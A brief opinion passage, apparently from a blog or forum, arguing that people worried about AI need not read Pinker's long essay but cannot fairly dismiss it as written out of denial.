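People who worry about AI are also short of time, and they don't have to spend 52 minutes reading Pinker's essay. They can say that they haven't read it, but they can't fairly claim that he wrote it because he is in denial.
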